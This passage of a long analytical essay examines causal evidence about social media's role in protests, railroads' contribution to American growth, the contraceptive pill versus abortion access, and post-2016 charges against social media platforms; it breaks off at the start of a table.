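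The click data are good evidence about the audience for these links, but much poorer evidence about what moved Egyptians. About 14 per cent of the clicks on Egyptian links came from inside Egypt, which is still roughly three-quarters of a million. That percentage depends on how many foreigners were watching. The most popular link about Egypt led to live video on a Japanese news site, and if the Japanese had lost interest, the Egyptian share would have risen with no change in what Egyptians did. The data also leave out text messages and most of what people did on Facebook. An organiser who read a link and told fifty neighbours would count as a single click, and nobody can match a click to a person who later marched.

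Other evidence in the same study is more damaging to the first verdict. In a survey of protesters in Tahrir Square, the centre of the Egyptian revolt, 13 per cent said they had used Twitter in their protest activities, compared with 92 per cent for television and 93 per cent for live conversation. The pattern across countries was nearly the opposite of what enthusiasts would predict. Yemen, where only about 2 per cent of people were online, had one of the most persistent protest movements, while the highly connected Gulf states saw little protest.

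On 28 January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off the internet and text messaging, but the protests continued. Aday and colleagues suggest that the shutdown may even have brought more people out. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour, the best-known advocate of this view, argues that people who could no longer follow events from home had to go outside and talk to each other. This is plausible, but the shutdown is a poor natural experiment. It affected the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group, and it came on a Friday that was already a major day of protest. The shutdown was also a provocation. And because the movement had already formed, the shutdown cannot show whether it would have formed without the internet.

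Aday and colleagues warned readers against dismissing social media, and did not claim to have shown that social media were unimportant. Some other sceptics were less careful. Ruling out an effect in 2010 was premature, because nobody yet had the right kind of evidence.

### A network that began at one university

The idea that social media caused the revolts combines three claims: that social media got people onto the streets, brought down governments, and led to democracy. Researchers have learned most about turnout, and the best study comes from Russia.

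On 4 December 2011 Russia held parliamentary elections, and by the end of the day people were sharing videos of ballot-stuffing in favour of the ruling party, United Russia. Protests broke out across the country the following weekend. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova asked whether protests were more likely and larger in cities where more people used VK, Russia's most popular social network and a site much like Facebook. They studied 625 cities with more than 20,000 inhabitants, excluding Moscow and St Petersburg.

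Comparing cities with more and fewer VK users would not show whether VK caused protests, because cities with many users may also have younger or richer residents, who could be more or less inclined to protest for other reasons. Enikolopov and colleagues instead used an accident in the site's early history that had given some cities more users.

Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He posted an invitation on a student forum and approved each account himself, so the first members were mostly students who had been at the university with him. Their friends and relatives in their hometowns joined next. Every new member gave others in the same town more reason to join, and five years later the towns that had sent more students to the university in Durov's time still had more VK users.

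The number of those students is the instrument, and it plays the same role as the hill that blocks a television signal in the earlier example. Towns that send many students to a leading university are unusual in other ways, so the researchers also held constant the number of students who were a few years older or younger than Durov's group. The remaining differences between towns come mostly from luck in when their students happened to go. Luck can matter here because the numbers are small, with fewer than 40 students in each of the three age groups in every town but one.

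A town with 10 per cent more students in Durov's group had about 1.3 per cent more VK users in 2011. The published estimates imply that it was about 0.6 percentage points more likely to have a protest. Dividing 0.6 by 1.3 gives the effect of 1 per cent more users, so 10 per cent more users raised the chance of a protest by about 4.6 percentage points. By the same method, 10 per cent more users increased the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

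The paper's abstract gives the increase as "4.6%", but the correct figure is 4.6 percentage points, as given in the text. If a city had a 20 per cent chance of a protest, an increase of 4.6 percentage points would raise it to 24.6 per cent, while an increase of 4.6 per cent would raise it only to 20.9 per cent.

The 19 per cent increase in protesters, on the other hand, is small in absolute terms. The average city had 117,000 people, of whom 15 per cent used VK. In cities with protests, only 0.4 per cent of the population took part. In an average city, then, 10 per cent more users (about 1,750 people) brought out 19 per cent more protesters (about 90 people). That is roughly fifty more protesters for every thousand extra users.

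Enikolopov and colleagues ran several placebo tests, checking whether their method found an effect on protests that took place before VK existed. Any such effect would have to come from something else about the towns. They found none for protests at the end of the Soviet Union, labour protests from 1997 to 2002, or social protests in 2005. They also repeated the first step with students from 62 other universities. Durov's group predicted VK's later spread better than the same age group did at all but four of them, and two of those four were also in St Petersburg, where students could easily have heard about the site early.

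The placebo tests are reassuring but not decisive, because some of the estimates for earlier protests are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one found for 2011. The main estimates are also imprecise, because who happened to study with Durov explains only a little of VK's spread. On a cautious calculation, 10 per cent more users could have raised the chance of a protest by anywhere from about 2 to 18 percentage points, and attendance by about 2 to 73 per cent. Both ranges are wide but exclude zero, so the study is much better evidence that VK increased protest than of how much it did.

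Without the instrument, the estimated effect on the chance of a protest is only about 0.6 percentage points, so correcting for confounders made the estimate larger. Perhaps the keenest VK users were people who did not usually protest, which would hide part of the effect in a simple comparison. Or perhaps VK mattered more in the towns where Durov's fellow students had helped it get started.

### More protest and more support for the government

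Enikolopov and colleagues also found that VK made the government more popular. In cities with more users, pro-government parties and candidates got larger shares of the vote in 2008, 2011, 2012 and 2016. In the 2011 election, 10 per cent more users added about 2.6 percentage points to United Russia's share, although this estimate too is very uncertain. In a large survey from the weeks before that election, people in cities with more VK users gave the president, the prime minister and the government higher ratings, and were somewhat less likely to say that they might join a protest.

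This was because VK was not a particularly rebellious place. Posts before the election mentioned Vladimir Putin and the ruling party much more often than the opposition. Most were neutral, many were jokes, and a few were poems.

VK increased protest, which a social network can do by leading more people to think the government is bad or by helping people who already think so to act together. One effect can increase protest even while the other reduces it. Suppose a hypothetical city has 1,000 discontented people, and 4 per cent of them, or 40, turn up to a protest. VK then arrives and makes 100 of them less unhappy, so that they are no longer discontented. The remaining 900 use it to find out where and when to meet and see that their friends are going, so 6 per cent of them turn up. The protest grows to 54 people, although fewer people in the city are discontented.

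Two other findings fit this explanation. VK had a larger effect on protest in larger cities, where organising a crowd is harder, but its effect on votes did not grow with city size. Fewer people also protested where users were split between VK and Facebook. In cities of more than 100,000 people, a typical increase in how evenly users were split went with 37 per cent lower attendance. Both sites carried plenty of reports about the fraud, but it is hard to arrange a march with people on the other network. This second finding is only a correlation, since the researchers had no instrument for the split.

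The argument has one gap. The survey took place before the election and the videos of fraud appeared afterwards, so VK could have made people more content for years and then furious within a week. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that the protesters' complaints went well beyond the fraud, and that VK was still helping the government at the polls in 2016. These points make coordination the better explanation, though not the only possible one.

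The Russian results contradict the broad claim that social media cannot get people onto the streets, but they are weaker evidence against Gladwell's narrower claim about danger. The first Russian protests were peaceful, and serious clashes with the police came only in May 2012. Going to a rally in December 2011 was less dangerous than registering voters in Mississippi in 1964.

### Facebook, one language at a time

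A finding from one country in one month might not hold elsewhere. Fergusson and Molina's *Facebook Causes Protests* tests for the effect in a large sample of countries over about fifteen years. Facebook opened to the world in September 2006, but only in English, and added other languages gradually. When a French version appeared, Facebook became more useful in French-speaking places, for reasons that had little to do with whether people there were about to protest.

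They estimate that without Facebook there would have been 14 to 26 per cent fewer protests worldwide, and that speaking a language in which Facebook was available made a person about 10 per cent more likely to take part in one. The second figure comes from surveys, whereas counts of protests usually rely on news reports. Facebook might simply have made protests more visible to journalists, but that would not make people more likely to tell an interviewer that they had been to one.

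Fergusson and Molina found no sign that Facebook chose to translate its site for countries where unrest was already growing, which could have biased their results. Protest had not been rising faster in countries whose languages Facebook was about to add, and unrest in a country did not predict a new translation. The results also do not depend on the overlap between Facebook's expansion and the Arab Spring.

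The figure of 14 to 26 per cent is more speculative than the rest of the study. It is extrapolated from differences between people who had Facebook in their language and people who did not to a world with no Facebook at all, where another network would probably have taken some of its place. Even taken at face value, the estimate means that about three-quarters or more of the protests would have happened without Facebook.

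Like the Russian study, this one points to coordination. Access to Facebook did not change people's opinions of their government or of democracy, but it made them feel freer to say what they thought. Fergusson and Molina also cite research on China, where protests and strikes spread between cities whose users shared each other's posts, and on 16 countries during the Arab Spring, where protests increased the day after Twitter users converged on particular hashtags. The Arab Spring result is the closest anyone has come to testing the original claim about 2011, but it does not establish cause and effect, because organisers planning a protest for the next day would produce both the hashtag and the crowd.

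### Governments and democracy

Bringing down a government is much harder than organising a large protest. Fergusson and Molina found that Facebook had no effect on regime change, democratisation or the quality of government. Governments rarely fall, so an average across countries could miss a real contribution in one or two of them. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that social media generally helped protesters overthrow dictators.

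In Russia the protests died down in 2012 without achieving anything tangible. Cities with more VK users then received less money from the federal government, which Enikolopov and colleagues interpret as punishment for allowing the protests. In Egypt Mubarak did fall, but nobody can say whether he would have fallen without Facebook. Aday and colleagues quote Wael Ghonim, who ran the revolt's best-known Facebook page, as saying that "it would have happened anyway". Ghonim was in a good position to know how the protest began, but he couldn't observe what would have happened without Facebook any more than others could.

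Events in Egypt after the uprising suggest why mass protest may not lead to democracy, or at least not to the democracy its organisers wanted. The young activists who had been prominent online urged people to reject a set of constitutional changes in a March 2011 referendum, but a large majority approved them. Islamist parties then swept the parliamentary elections, while activists and liberals did very badly. Fergusson and Molina found that access to Facebook increased protest but did not make people more likely to vote, sign petitions or take part in organisations. They did find one clear benefit, a decrease in violent conflict within countries. Protest may have given people another outlet for their anger, or the risk of being filmed may have deterred violence.

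Rulers also learned to use the same tools. Bahrain's government helped to flood Twitter and Facebook with supportive voices in 2011, and other governments used social media to find activists and arrest or kill them. Fergusson and Molina found that Facebook also helps to mobilise people against the opposition, especially in the least democratic places. Even enthusiasts such as Howard observed, in *The Upheavals in Egypt and Tunisia* (2011, with Muzammil Hussain), that authoritarian governments had eventually made social media part of their strategies against the uprisings.

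Russia shows how quickly this can happen. During the protests the security service asked Durov to block opposition groups on VK, and he refused. By 2014 he had lost control of the company and left the country, and the state had begun to censor and manipulate social media systematically. The Russian estimates therefore describe a fairly free network, before the state began systematic control. The same network might have had a very different effect on protest three years later.

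### The revolts of 2025

In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked most of the large social media platforms, and young people protested against the ban and against corruption. Nineteen people died in the clashes, according to an Al Jazeera headline cited in *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025), a paper on internet control. The prime minister resigned, and protesters then used Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers, to debate who should replace him. Later that month young people in Madagascar began protesting over water and power cuts, and in October the army removed the president. Commentators soon credited Discord and TikTok, much as they had credited Twitter in 2009.

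No causal study of either revolt seems to have appeared yet. Nepal's social media ban is a poor natural experiment because it has the same flaws as Egypt's shutdown and was one of the things people were protesting about. A rise in protest after the ban could mean that social media had been keeping people at home, or only that Nepalis were angry about the ban. Researchers would do better to look for chance differences in how widely Discord or TikTok had spread in different towns beforehand, as Enikolopov and colleagues did for VK. Even a good study of that kind would explain who turned out, but not whether the two governments would have survived without social media.

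Research on still more recent protests resembles the early work on the Arab Spring. *Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation* (2026) traces how Italian students organised in the autumn of 2026. They filled a WhatsApp community to its limit and moved to Telegram. After the protests, their network split into a radical branch and a more moderate one. The paper records in detail how the students used the two apps, but estimating how many would have marched without the apps would need a comparison with places or people that had less access.

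## Were railroads and the contraceptive pill given the right amount of credit?

American railroads were credited with the country's economic growth for generations, while Twitter's credit for the Iranian protests lasted about a year. Railroads spread across the country in the nineteenth century as its economy rose to world prominence, and early historians often presumed that growth would have been impossible without them. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economist Robert Fogel considered what Americans would have done without railroads and concluded that the country would have lost at most 2.7 per cent of its output in 1890. Sixty years later, two other economists put the loss at up to 27 per cent.

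### The cost of doing without

Fogel's measure, the social saving, is the extra cost of doing the same work without the technology. For railroads, it is the extra cost of carrying the same goods by river, canal and wagon. Suppose a farm 5 miles from a station and 30 miles from a river sends wheat to a distant city. The distances are invented, but the rates are Fogel's, as listed in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck, 2025).

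| Cost per ton | With the railroad | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wagon (23.1 cents a mile) | 5 miles: $1.16 | 30 miles: $6.93 |
| Loading onto train or boat | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Train (0.63 cents a mile) or boat (0.49 cents) | 500 miles: $3.15 | 600 miles: $2.94 |
| Total | $4.81 | $10.37 |

The railroad saves $5.56 a ton, or $5,560 if the farm ships 1,000 tons. Boats were cheaper per mile than trains, so the whole saving comes from the shorter wagon trip. Fogel regarded such a figure as an upper limit because, without the railroad, the farmer could pay the extra $5,560 and carry on as before. He would grow less wheat or switch to something else only if doing so cost him less than that.

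*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013), a paper that shares its title with Fogel's book, explains how he estimated what the economy would have lost without railroads. Carrying farm goods from the Midwest to the East and South would have cost $73 million more, and farmers near water would have paid another $94 million for transport within regions. Fogel assumed that land more than 40 miles from a navigable waterway would have become useless for farming, which added $154 million in lost rent. The total was $321 million, in an economy of $12 billion. Fogel thought even this was too high, because Americans could have dug more canals.

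### Every county at once

Comparing counties that got a railroad with counties that did not is a natural but limited way to check Fogel's result, because a new line also affects places it doesn't reach. It may take customers from a river town, or give a county that already has a railroad somewhere new to sell. We can therefore learn from the comparison which counties did better than others, but little about the country as a whole.

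Donaldson and Hornbeck dealt with this by calculating each county's market access, which they built from the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties. A simple version of the formula is

market access of county c = sum over all other counties d of (population of d) × (cost of trade between c and d)^(−θ)

where θ sets how quickly trade falls as its cost rises. A county's market access can change because of a railroad hundreds of miles away, so the measure includes the spillovers. It also helps with confounders. Railroad companies may have built lines where they expected growth, but they had less reason to consider a particular county's prospects when building in another state. The results held up when Donaldson and Hornbeck used only changes in access to distant markets.

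A 1 per cent rise in market access raised the value of a county's farmland by about 1.1 per cent. Removing every railroad in 1890 would have reduced the value of American farmland by 64 per cent, an annual loss equal to 3.4 per cent of national output. The version of the paper published in 2016 gives the annual loss as 3.2 per cent.

Donaldson and Hornbeck got nearly the same answer as Fogel with a very different method, but this supports him less than it seems to. They measured the loss through farmland, and all the farmland in the country yielded only 5.35 per cent of national output a year, so they could not have found a much larger loss. They said that anyone who wanted to revive the idea that railroads were indispensable would have to look at other parts of the economy.

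### Production that would never have happened

*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) uses census data on manufacturing to challenge mainly Fogel's upper limit on the railroads' economic contribution. Fogel assumed that if a factory shrinks for lack of a railroad, the workers and materials it stops using are worth as much elsewhere. This is true if every business grows until its last dollar of inputs produces a dollar of output. In the census, though, manufacturers spent on average only about 80 cents for each dollar of sales. Some could charge more than their costs because they had little competition, and others could not borrow enough to expand.

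Suppose a railroad leads one of these factories to buy $80 more of labour and materials and sell $100 more of goods. The country gains $20, which shows up neither in freight bills nor in the price of land. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railroads, productivity in 1890 would have been 26.7 per cent lower, a loss worth 26.7 per cent of national output. (Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2019), in *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing*, an earlier draft, gave 25 per cent.)

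Most of that figure comes from multiplying three numbers. The average gap between the value of extra output and its cost was 13.2 cents per dollar of sales. Total sales were 1.6 times national output, because businesses sell to each other as well as to consumers. Without railroads, the economy would have used about two-thirds less labour, materials and capital, a fall of 1.11 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying 0.132 by 1.6 and 1.11 gives a logarithmic fall of 0.234, or a loss of about 21 per cent. The other 6 percentage points arise because activity would have moved away from the counties with the largest gaps.

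The answer grew about eightfold because Hornbeck and Rotemberg put a value on production that the earlier studies had assumed the country could lose without being worse off. They did not find a mistake in the earlier arithmetic, and their own model gives a loss of land value worth 3.5 per cent of output, close to the earlier result. If they set the gaps to zero, the 26.7 per cent disappears.

### How many people would have come to America?

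The fall of two-thirds in the economy's inputs depends on an assumption about migration. In the main estimate, without railroads, people leave or never arrive until the remaining workers earn the same real wage as they did with railroads, which leaves the 1890 population 66 per cent lower. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also tried smaller population declines.

| Population without railroads | Loss of productivity | Fall in workers' real wages |
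|---|---|---|
| 66% lower | 26.7% | None |
| 51% lower | 20% | 13% |
| 33% lower | 14% | 22% |
| Unchanged | 5.5% | 33% |

The third row excludes immigrants and their white American-born children. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the true figure is between those in the first and last rows.

The last row is the worst outcome for workers, even though it seems to show that Fogel was nearly right. The same number of people would have had to crowd into the areas near water, and their real wages would have fallen by a third. Fogel's 2.7 per cent measures a separate loss, the extra spending on transport, so it has to be added to the 5.5. Even with a fixed population, the total is about three times his estimate.

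The headline figure's 99 per cent confidence interval, 24.7 to 26.9 per cent, makes it look far more certain than it is, because the interval covers only chance variation in the measured gaps. If the gaps existed only in manufacturing, the loss would be 16.5 per cent. The census could also have missed some of the manufacturers' costs, and any missing cost would look like a gap. *Productivity Shocks and Input Misallocation* (2023) notes that firms have to choose their inputs before they know how productive they will be, so gaps can differ between firms even when every firm chooses as well as it can. That is probably a bigger problem for the 5.5 per cent figure, which comes from differences between counties, than for the 26.7 per cent figure, which comes mostly from the average gap.

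The economic historian Paul David had raised a related objection in 1969. He argued that Fogel had ignored economies of scale, which also make lost production costly. Fogel replied ten years later that they were too small to matter. Another forty years passed before someone digitised the detailed census tables and estimated a quantity closely related to the one in dispute.

Fogel was far more rigorous than the historians he corrected, but his conclusion was still partly premature. He was right to ask what people would have done without railroads, and right that growth would not have stopped. Even a loss of 26.7 per cent equals only about twelve years of productivity growth at the rate of the time. But his claim that the loss could not exceed 2.7 per cent depended on an assumption he had not tested. The railroads probably deserve several times the credit he gave them, though the exact multiple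 depends on how many immigrants would have stayed at home.

### The pill and the age of majority

The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960. Over the next two decades women married later, had children later and entered professions that had been almost entirely male. In 1999 The Economist called the pill "the most important scientific advance of the twentieth century". The pill's spread could equally have been a result of these changes, since women who already wanted careers had more reason to use it.

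Differences in state law let economists estimate the pill's effects. In the 1960s most states did not let unmarried women under 21 get the pill without a parent's consent. States then lowered the age at which people could consent to medical care, in different years and often for reasons unrelated to contraception. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, in *The Power of the Pill* (2002), used these differences to show that women graduates with early access married later and were more likely to take advanced degrees. Early access reduced the share who married before age 23 by 2 percentage points. Bailey, in *More Power to the Pill* (2006), reported that early access made women much less likely to have a first child before 22, and led more of them to take paid work and work longer hours.

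Bailey made the first correction herself. She had lost her original computer code when a hard disk failed, and when other researchers asked for it, she could not reproduce her results on births. In *Erratum and Addendum*, Bailey (2009) traced the problem to three errors. Together they gave one small group, women in the 1995 survey who had married more than once, a hundred times too much weight. Correcting the errors lowered the estimated reduction in early births from between 7 and 9 percentage points to about 1 or 1.5.

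She still thought the pill had mattered. The remaining effect appeared only between the ages of 18 and 21, when the laws applied. It was larger, at 2 to 2.8 points, among women born before 1950, who were already 21 or older when the first states legalised abortion.

Caitlin Myers then went through statutes, court rulings and newspaper reports for all fifty states and the District of Columbia in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?* (2012). Her date for when teenagers could first get the pill on their own differed from Goldin and Katz's in 27 of the 51 places, and from Bailey's in 20. Bailey, for example, listed Maryland among the states that had changed their laws before 1970, but on Myers's dates a Maryland woman born in 1951 could not get the pill on her own until she was 20. When Myers repeated Goldin and Katz's marriage calculation with their data and her dates, the effect fell from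 2 percentage points to almost exactly zero.

### Two causes at the same time

Besides the problem of wrong dates, researchers could mistake an effect of abortion for an effect of the pill. Abortion became legal in a few states around 1970 and in the rest in 1973, and young women often gained the right to consent to the pill and to abortion at about the same time. An invented example with ten equally large states shows how this can happen and how to separate the two effects.

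| What young women can get | Number of states | Women who give birth before 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 16% |
| Only the pill | 1 | 16% |
| Only abortion | 1 | 11% |
| Both | 4 | 11% |

In this example the pill has no effect. An average of 12 per cent of women give birth before 19 in the five states with the pill, against 15 per cent in the five without it. A simple comparison would credit the pill with this 3-point difference, which arises because states with the pill usually have abortion available too. Comparing only states with the same abortion law corrects the mistake. With or without the pill, the figure is 16 per cent where abortion is unavailable and 11 per cent where it is available. But this correction depends on the two states that have either the pill or abortion without the other. If every state had introduced both together, no amount of data from those states could have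 separated their effects.

Myers followed the same logic using changes within states over time. She also separated places where the pill or abortion was legal but minors needed a parent's consent from places where they could decide for themselves. She estimated that without access to either, 16.2 per cent of women would have given birth before 19. Legal abortion cut that by 2.8 percentage points, or by 5 points if minors could consent. The pill had little or no effect. Where minors could consent to abortion, marriages before 19 fell by 5.5 points, and marriages followed by a birth within eight months fell by 5.6. Abortion evidently delayed marriage mainly by preventing weddings that pregnancy would have forced. Myers reached the same conclusion in the published version, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017). *What can economic research tell us about the effect of abortion access* (2021),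 which Myers co-wrote for Brookings, gives the final estimates as 34 per cent fewer teenage mothers and 20 per cent fewer teenage brides.

Myers uses a rough calculation to explain why a very effective contraceptive did not reduce births. Among women born in 1945, 31 per cent had had sex by 18, and those who had faced about a 63 per cent chance of pregnancy within a year. For women born in 1955, that chance had fallen to 49 per cent, partly because of the pill, but 47 per cent had had sex by 18. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all women who would become pregnant within a year, which is 20 per cent for the older group and 23 per cent for the younger. Pregnancies across the whole group therefore did not fall, even though the pill protected the women who used it. Myers suggests that the pill contributed to the increase in sexual activity, but her only evidence is that the two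 happened together.

Myers's results allow for some effect from the pill. In 1971, 42 per cent of legal abortions were for women from another state, which makes comparisons based on the law in a woman's home state less reliable. States that gave early access to the pill in those years also tended to be near New York, where abortion was legal. Myers therefore repeated her analysis using only states where abortion was already legal and states more than 500 miles from the main places that offered it. In those states, letting young women consent to the pill reduced births before 19 by 2.4 points, compared with 6.4 for abortion.

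Legal abortion also came too late to explain all of the decline in early marriage and motherhood. The decline began among women born in 1940 and continued among those born over the next six years, nearly all of whom had turned 21 before any state made abortion widely available. Myers's estimates suggest that the pill was not the main reason for this initial decline either, so much of it may have had another cause.

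### What happened to the careers?

Myers studied marriage and first births, but did not test whether the pill helped women enter professions, earn more or work longer hours. She also noted that her results do not contradict separate evidence that the pill greatly reduced births among married women. Still, the argument that it helped women's careers depended mostly on it delaying marriage and motherhood. If it delayed neither, any help it gave their careers must have come in some other way, perhaps by making young women more confident that they could finish a long degree.

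Lindo, Pineda-Torres and colleagues, in *Legal Access to Reproductive Control Technology, Women's Education, and Earnings Approaching Retirement* (2020), tested the career claims with both sets of dates. With the dates from Bailey and her co-authors, being able to consent to the pill from age 18 through 20 added 0.37 years of education. With Myers's dates it added 0.20 years, with an uncertainty range of −0.15 to 0.55, which is too imprecise to contradict the first result. The effect on employment held up better. Among women in their late twenties, early access raised the share with a job covered by Social Security by 7.6 percentage points with the older dates and 5.5 with Myers's. They found no clear effect on women's hourly pay in their fifties.

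*Power of the Pill?* (Deneault 2024) questioned the usual difference-in-differences method itself. When states change their laws in different years, this method partly compares states that changed later with states that changed earlier. If the law's effect is still growing in the earlier states, they make a bad comparison group, and the estimate can even have the wrong sign. With Myers's dates and the usual method, the pill appeared to increase the share of women who finished college, but the result was no longer reliable with newer methods that avoid these bad comparisons.

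Deneault also found that college completion and women's choice of male-dominated subjects were already following different trends in different states before abortion became legal, so the parallel trends assumption probably fails for those outcomes. This weakens any argument that uses the same laws to credit abortion instead of the pill for women's education. It does not overturn Myers's results, which concern births and marriages and grew stronger when she allowed for separate trends in each state.

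Popular accounts rarely mention the dispute. Goldin won the economics Nobel in 2023, and a poster from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) still credits the pill with giving women new opportunities. The pill may well have done so for careers, though the evidence is mixed. For teenage marriage and motherhood, the evidence for an effect is stronger for abortion than for the pill.

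## Have the charges made against social media since 2016 held up?

In 2011 many commentators believed that Facebook and Twitter were spreading democracy. In 2016, after Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump, people began to blame the same platforms for damaging democracy. A second charge, that social media had made a generation of teenagers anxious and depressed, grew louder over the following years. Researchers could test both charges sooner than they had tested those against television, partly because they can change what one person sees on social media without changing what everyone else sees. But many of these tests can miss effects that depend on large numbers of people using a platform at once.

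### Cambridge Analytica

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data about Facebook users from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic who had collected it through an app. Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed to hold up to 5,000 data points on every American adult, according to the technology news site DIGIT. After newspapers exposed the arrangement in 2018, many people concluded that psychological profiling had helped swing the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election.

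Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office or ICO (2020), searched 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. It found that Cambridge Analytica had built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools, and that some of its staff worried about their leaders' public claims about its influence. By one estimate, the company had bought 130 billion data points, or about 520 for each of roughly 250 million American adults, a tenth of Nix's figure. In the British referendum, it made some early enquiries about data from UKIP, an anti-EU party, but apparently did not pursue them.

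The charge about the referendum has therefore not held up. Nobody has proved the charge about Trump's victory, but the ICO did not test it, because it was investigating how the company handled data and could not measure whether the company's adverts changed votes.

Some reports then went too far in the other direction, such as the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020). The ICO had found Facebook data in personal Gmail accounts, and wrote that Cambridge Analytica's poor practices would probably have brought further penalties if it had stayed in business. Facebook paid a fine of £500,000, and Nix was banned from running a British company for seven years.

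Better evidence about targeted adverts comes from the 2020 presidential election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment with nearly 63,000 users, some of whom were randomly chosen to see no political adverts for the last six weeks of the campaign. The experiment detected no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. Campaigns had aimed most of their adverts at people who already supported them, so there were few people to win over.

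### Russian accounts

In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that impersonated Americans. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) matched surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts in their timelines to find out what they had actually received.

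In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent received about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organisations. The average of 4 is misleading because 1 per cent of respondents received 70 per cent of the Russian posts. If that concentration held in the final month, about fifteen people each received 280 a day, and everyone else averaged about one. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between these posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes.

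The Russian posts mostly reached people who were going to vote for Trump anyway, which is a good reason to doubt that they persuaded many voters. But the study is weak evidence about the effect of heavy exposure, because only about fifteen of its participants were heavily exposed. It also could not have detected an effect just large enough to decide the election. Trump won the three deciding states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, about 0.6 per cent of the votes cast there. The study also covers only Twitter, not Facebook or the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. A large effect on the electorate is very unlikely, so the charge has narrowed to a small one, which remains possible but may be impossible to detect.

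### Filter bubbles and the 2020 election

Many critics thought the platforms' ordinary operation did more damage than any foreign agent. They argued that the algorithms that choose what appears in a feed trap people in filter bubbles, where they see mostly opinions they already hold and become more extreme. In 2020 a team of academics tested this with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta supplied the data and helped design the experiments, but had no right to block the results.

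Political bubbles on Facebook were real, but most users also saw content from outside them. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that the median American user got 50 per cent of what they saw from politically like-minded sources and 15 per cent from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Politics made up 7 per cent of what the median user saw.

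The researchers then reduced like-minded content for some of 23,377 users from 54 per cent of what they saw to 36 per cent for three months. This made no measurable difference to eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Other users got a chronological feed instead of one ranked by an algorithm. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that this greatly changed what people saw but did not change their attitudes. A third experiment removed reshared posts, which had no significant effect on polarisation either, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

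These are good experiments, and they are strong evidence against the idea that a few weeks in a filter bubble radicalises people, but they are less conclusive about smaller effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. An effect just under 0.12 standard deviations would therefore equal more than five years of growth.

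Allcott and colleagues had people leave the platforms altogether. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid a random 27 per cent of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 to stay away for the first week only. Turnout did not change, but those who left Facebook knew less about recent news and took part in politics less, mainly because they stopped posting about politics and signing petitions online.

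Two other results are harder to interpret. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by 0.031 standard deviations, about as much as it usually grows in a year and a half. It also shifted votes away from Trump, as if 1.3 per cent of his voters had switched to Joe Biden. If Facebook had no effect on votes, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1.5 per cent of the time. But a study that tests many outcomes will find some differences by chance, and after the researchers adjusted for this, neither result met the standard they had set in advance. They describe the effect on polarisation as close to zero. It is equally fair to call it small and uncertain, and to say that the effect on votes, if real and general, could decide a close election.

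### Did Meta change the comparison?

During the experiment with the chronological feed, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to hold back false claims of voter fraud. The control group was still using the algorithm, so its feed changed in the middle of the study. The published report did not mention this. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in this period.

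Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content made up a 41 per cent smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Some readers took this to mean that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. The emergency changes could explain part of the difference. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share is 59. If the changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the study, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). By this rough calculation, the difference between the feeds would shrink from 41 per cent to 22 per cent.

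That correction is probably too large, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, so their numbers aren't exactly comparable. By this calculation, the criticism roughly halves the finding but doesn't reverse it. It weakens the result on attitudes more, because for much of the study people with a chronological feed were compared with users of a version of Facebook with unusually little untrustworthy content. Nobody outside the company knows exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis with those changes excluded.

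### Switching the algorithm on

All the Meta experiments took something away from people who had been using it for years. In the summer of 2023, another team also tested the reverse on X, which Elon Musk had just renamed from Twitter. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and about a quarter had chosen the chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks, without the company's help. The table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with similar users who kept their existing feed.

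| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
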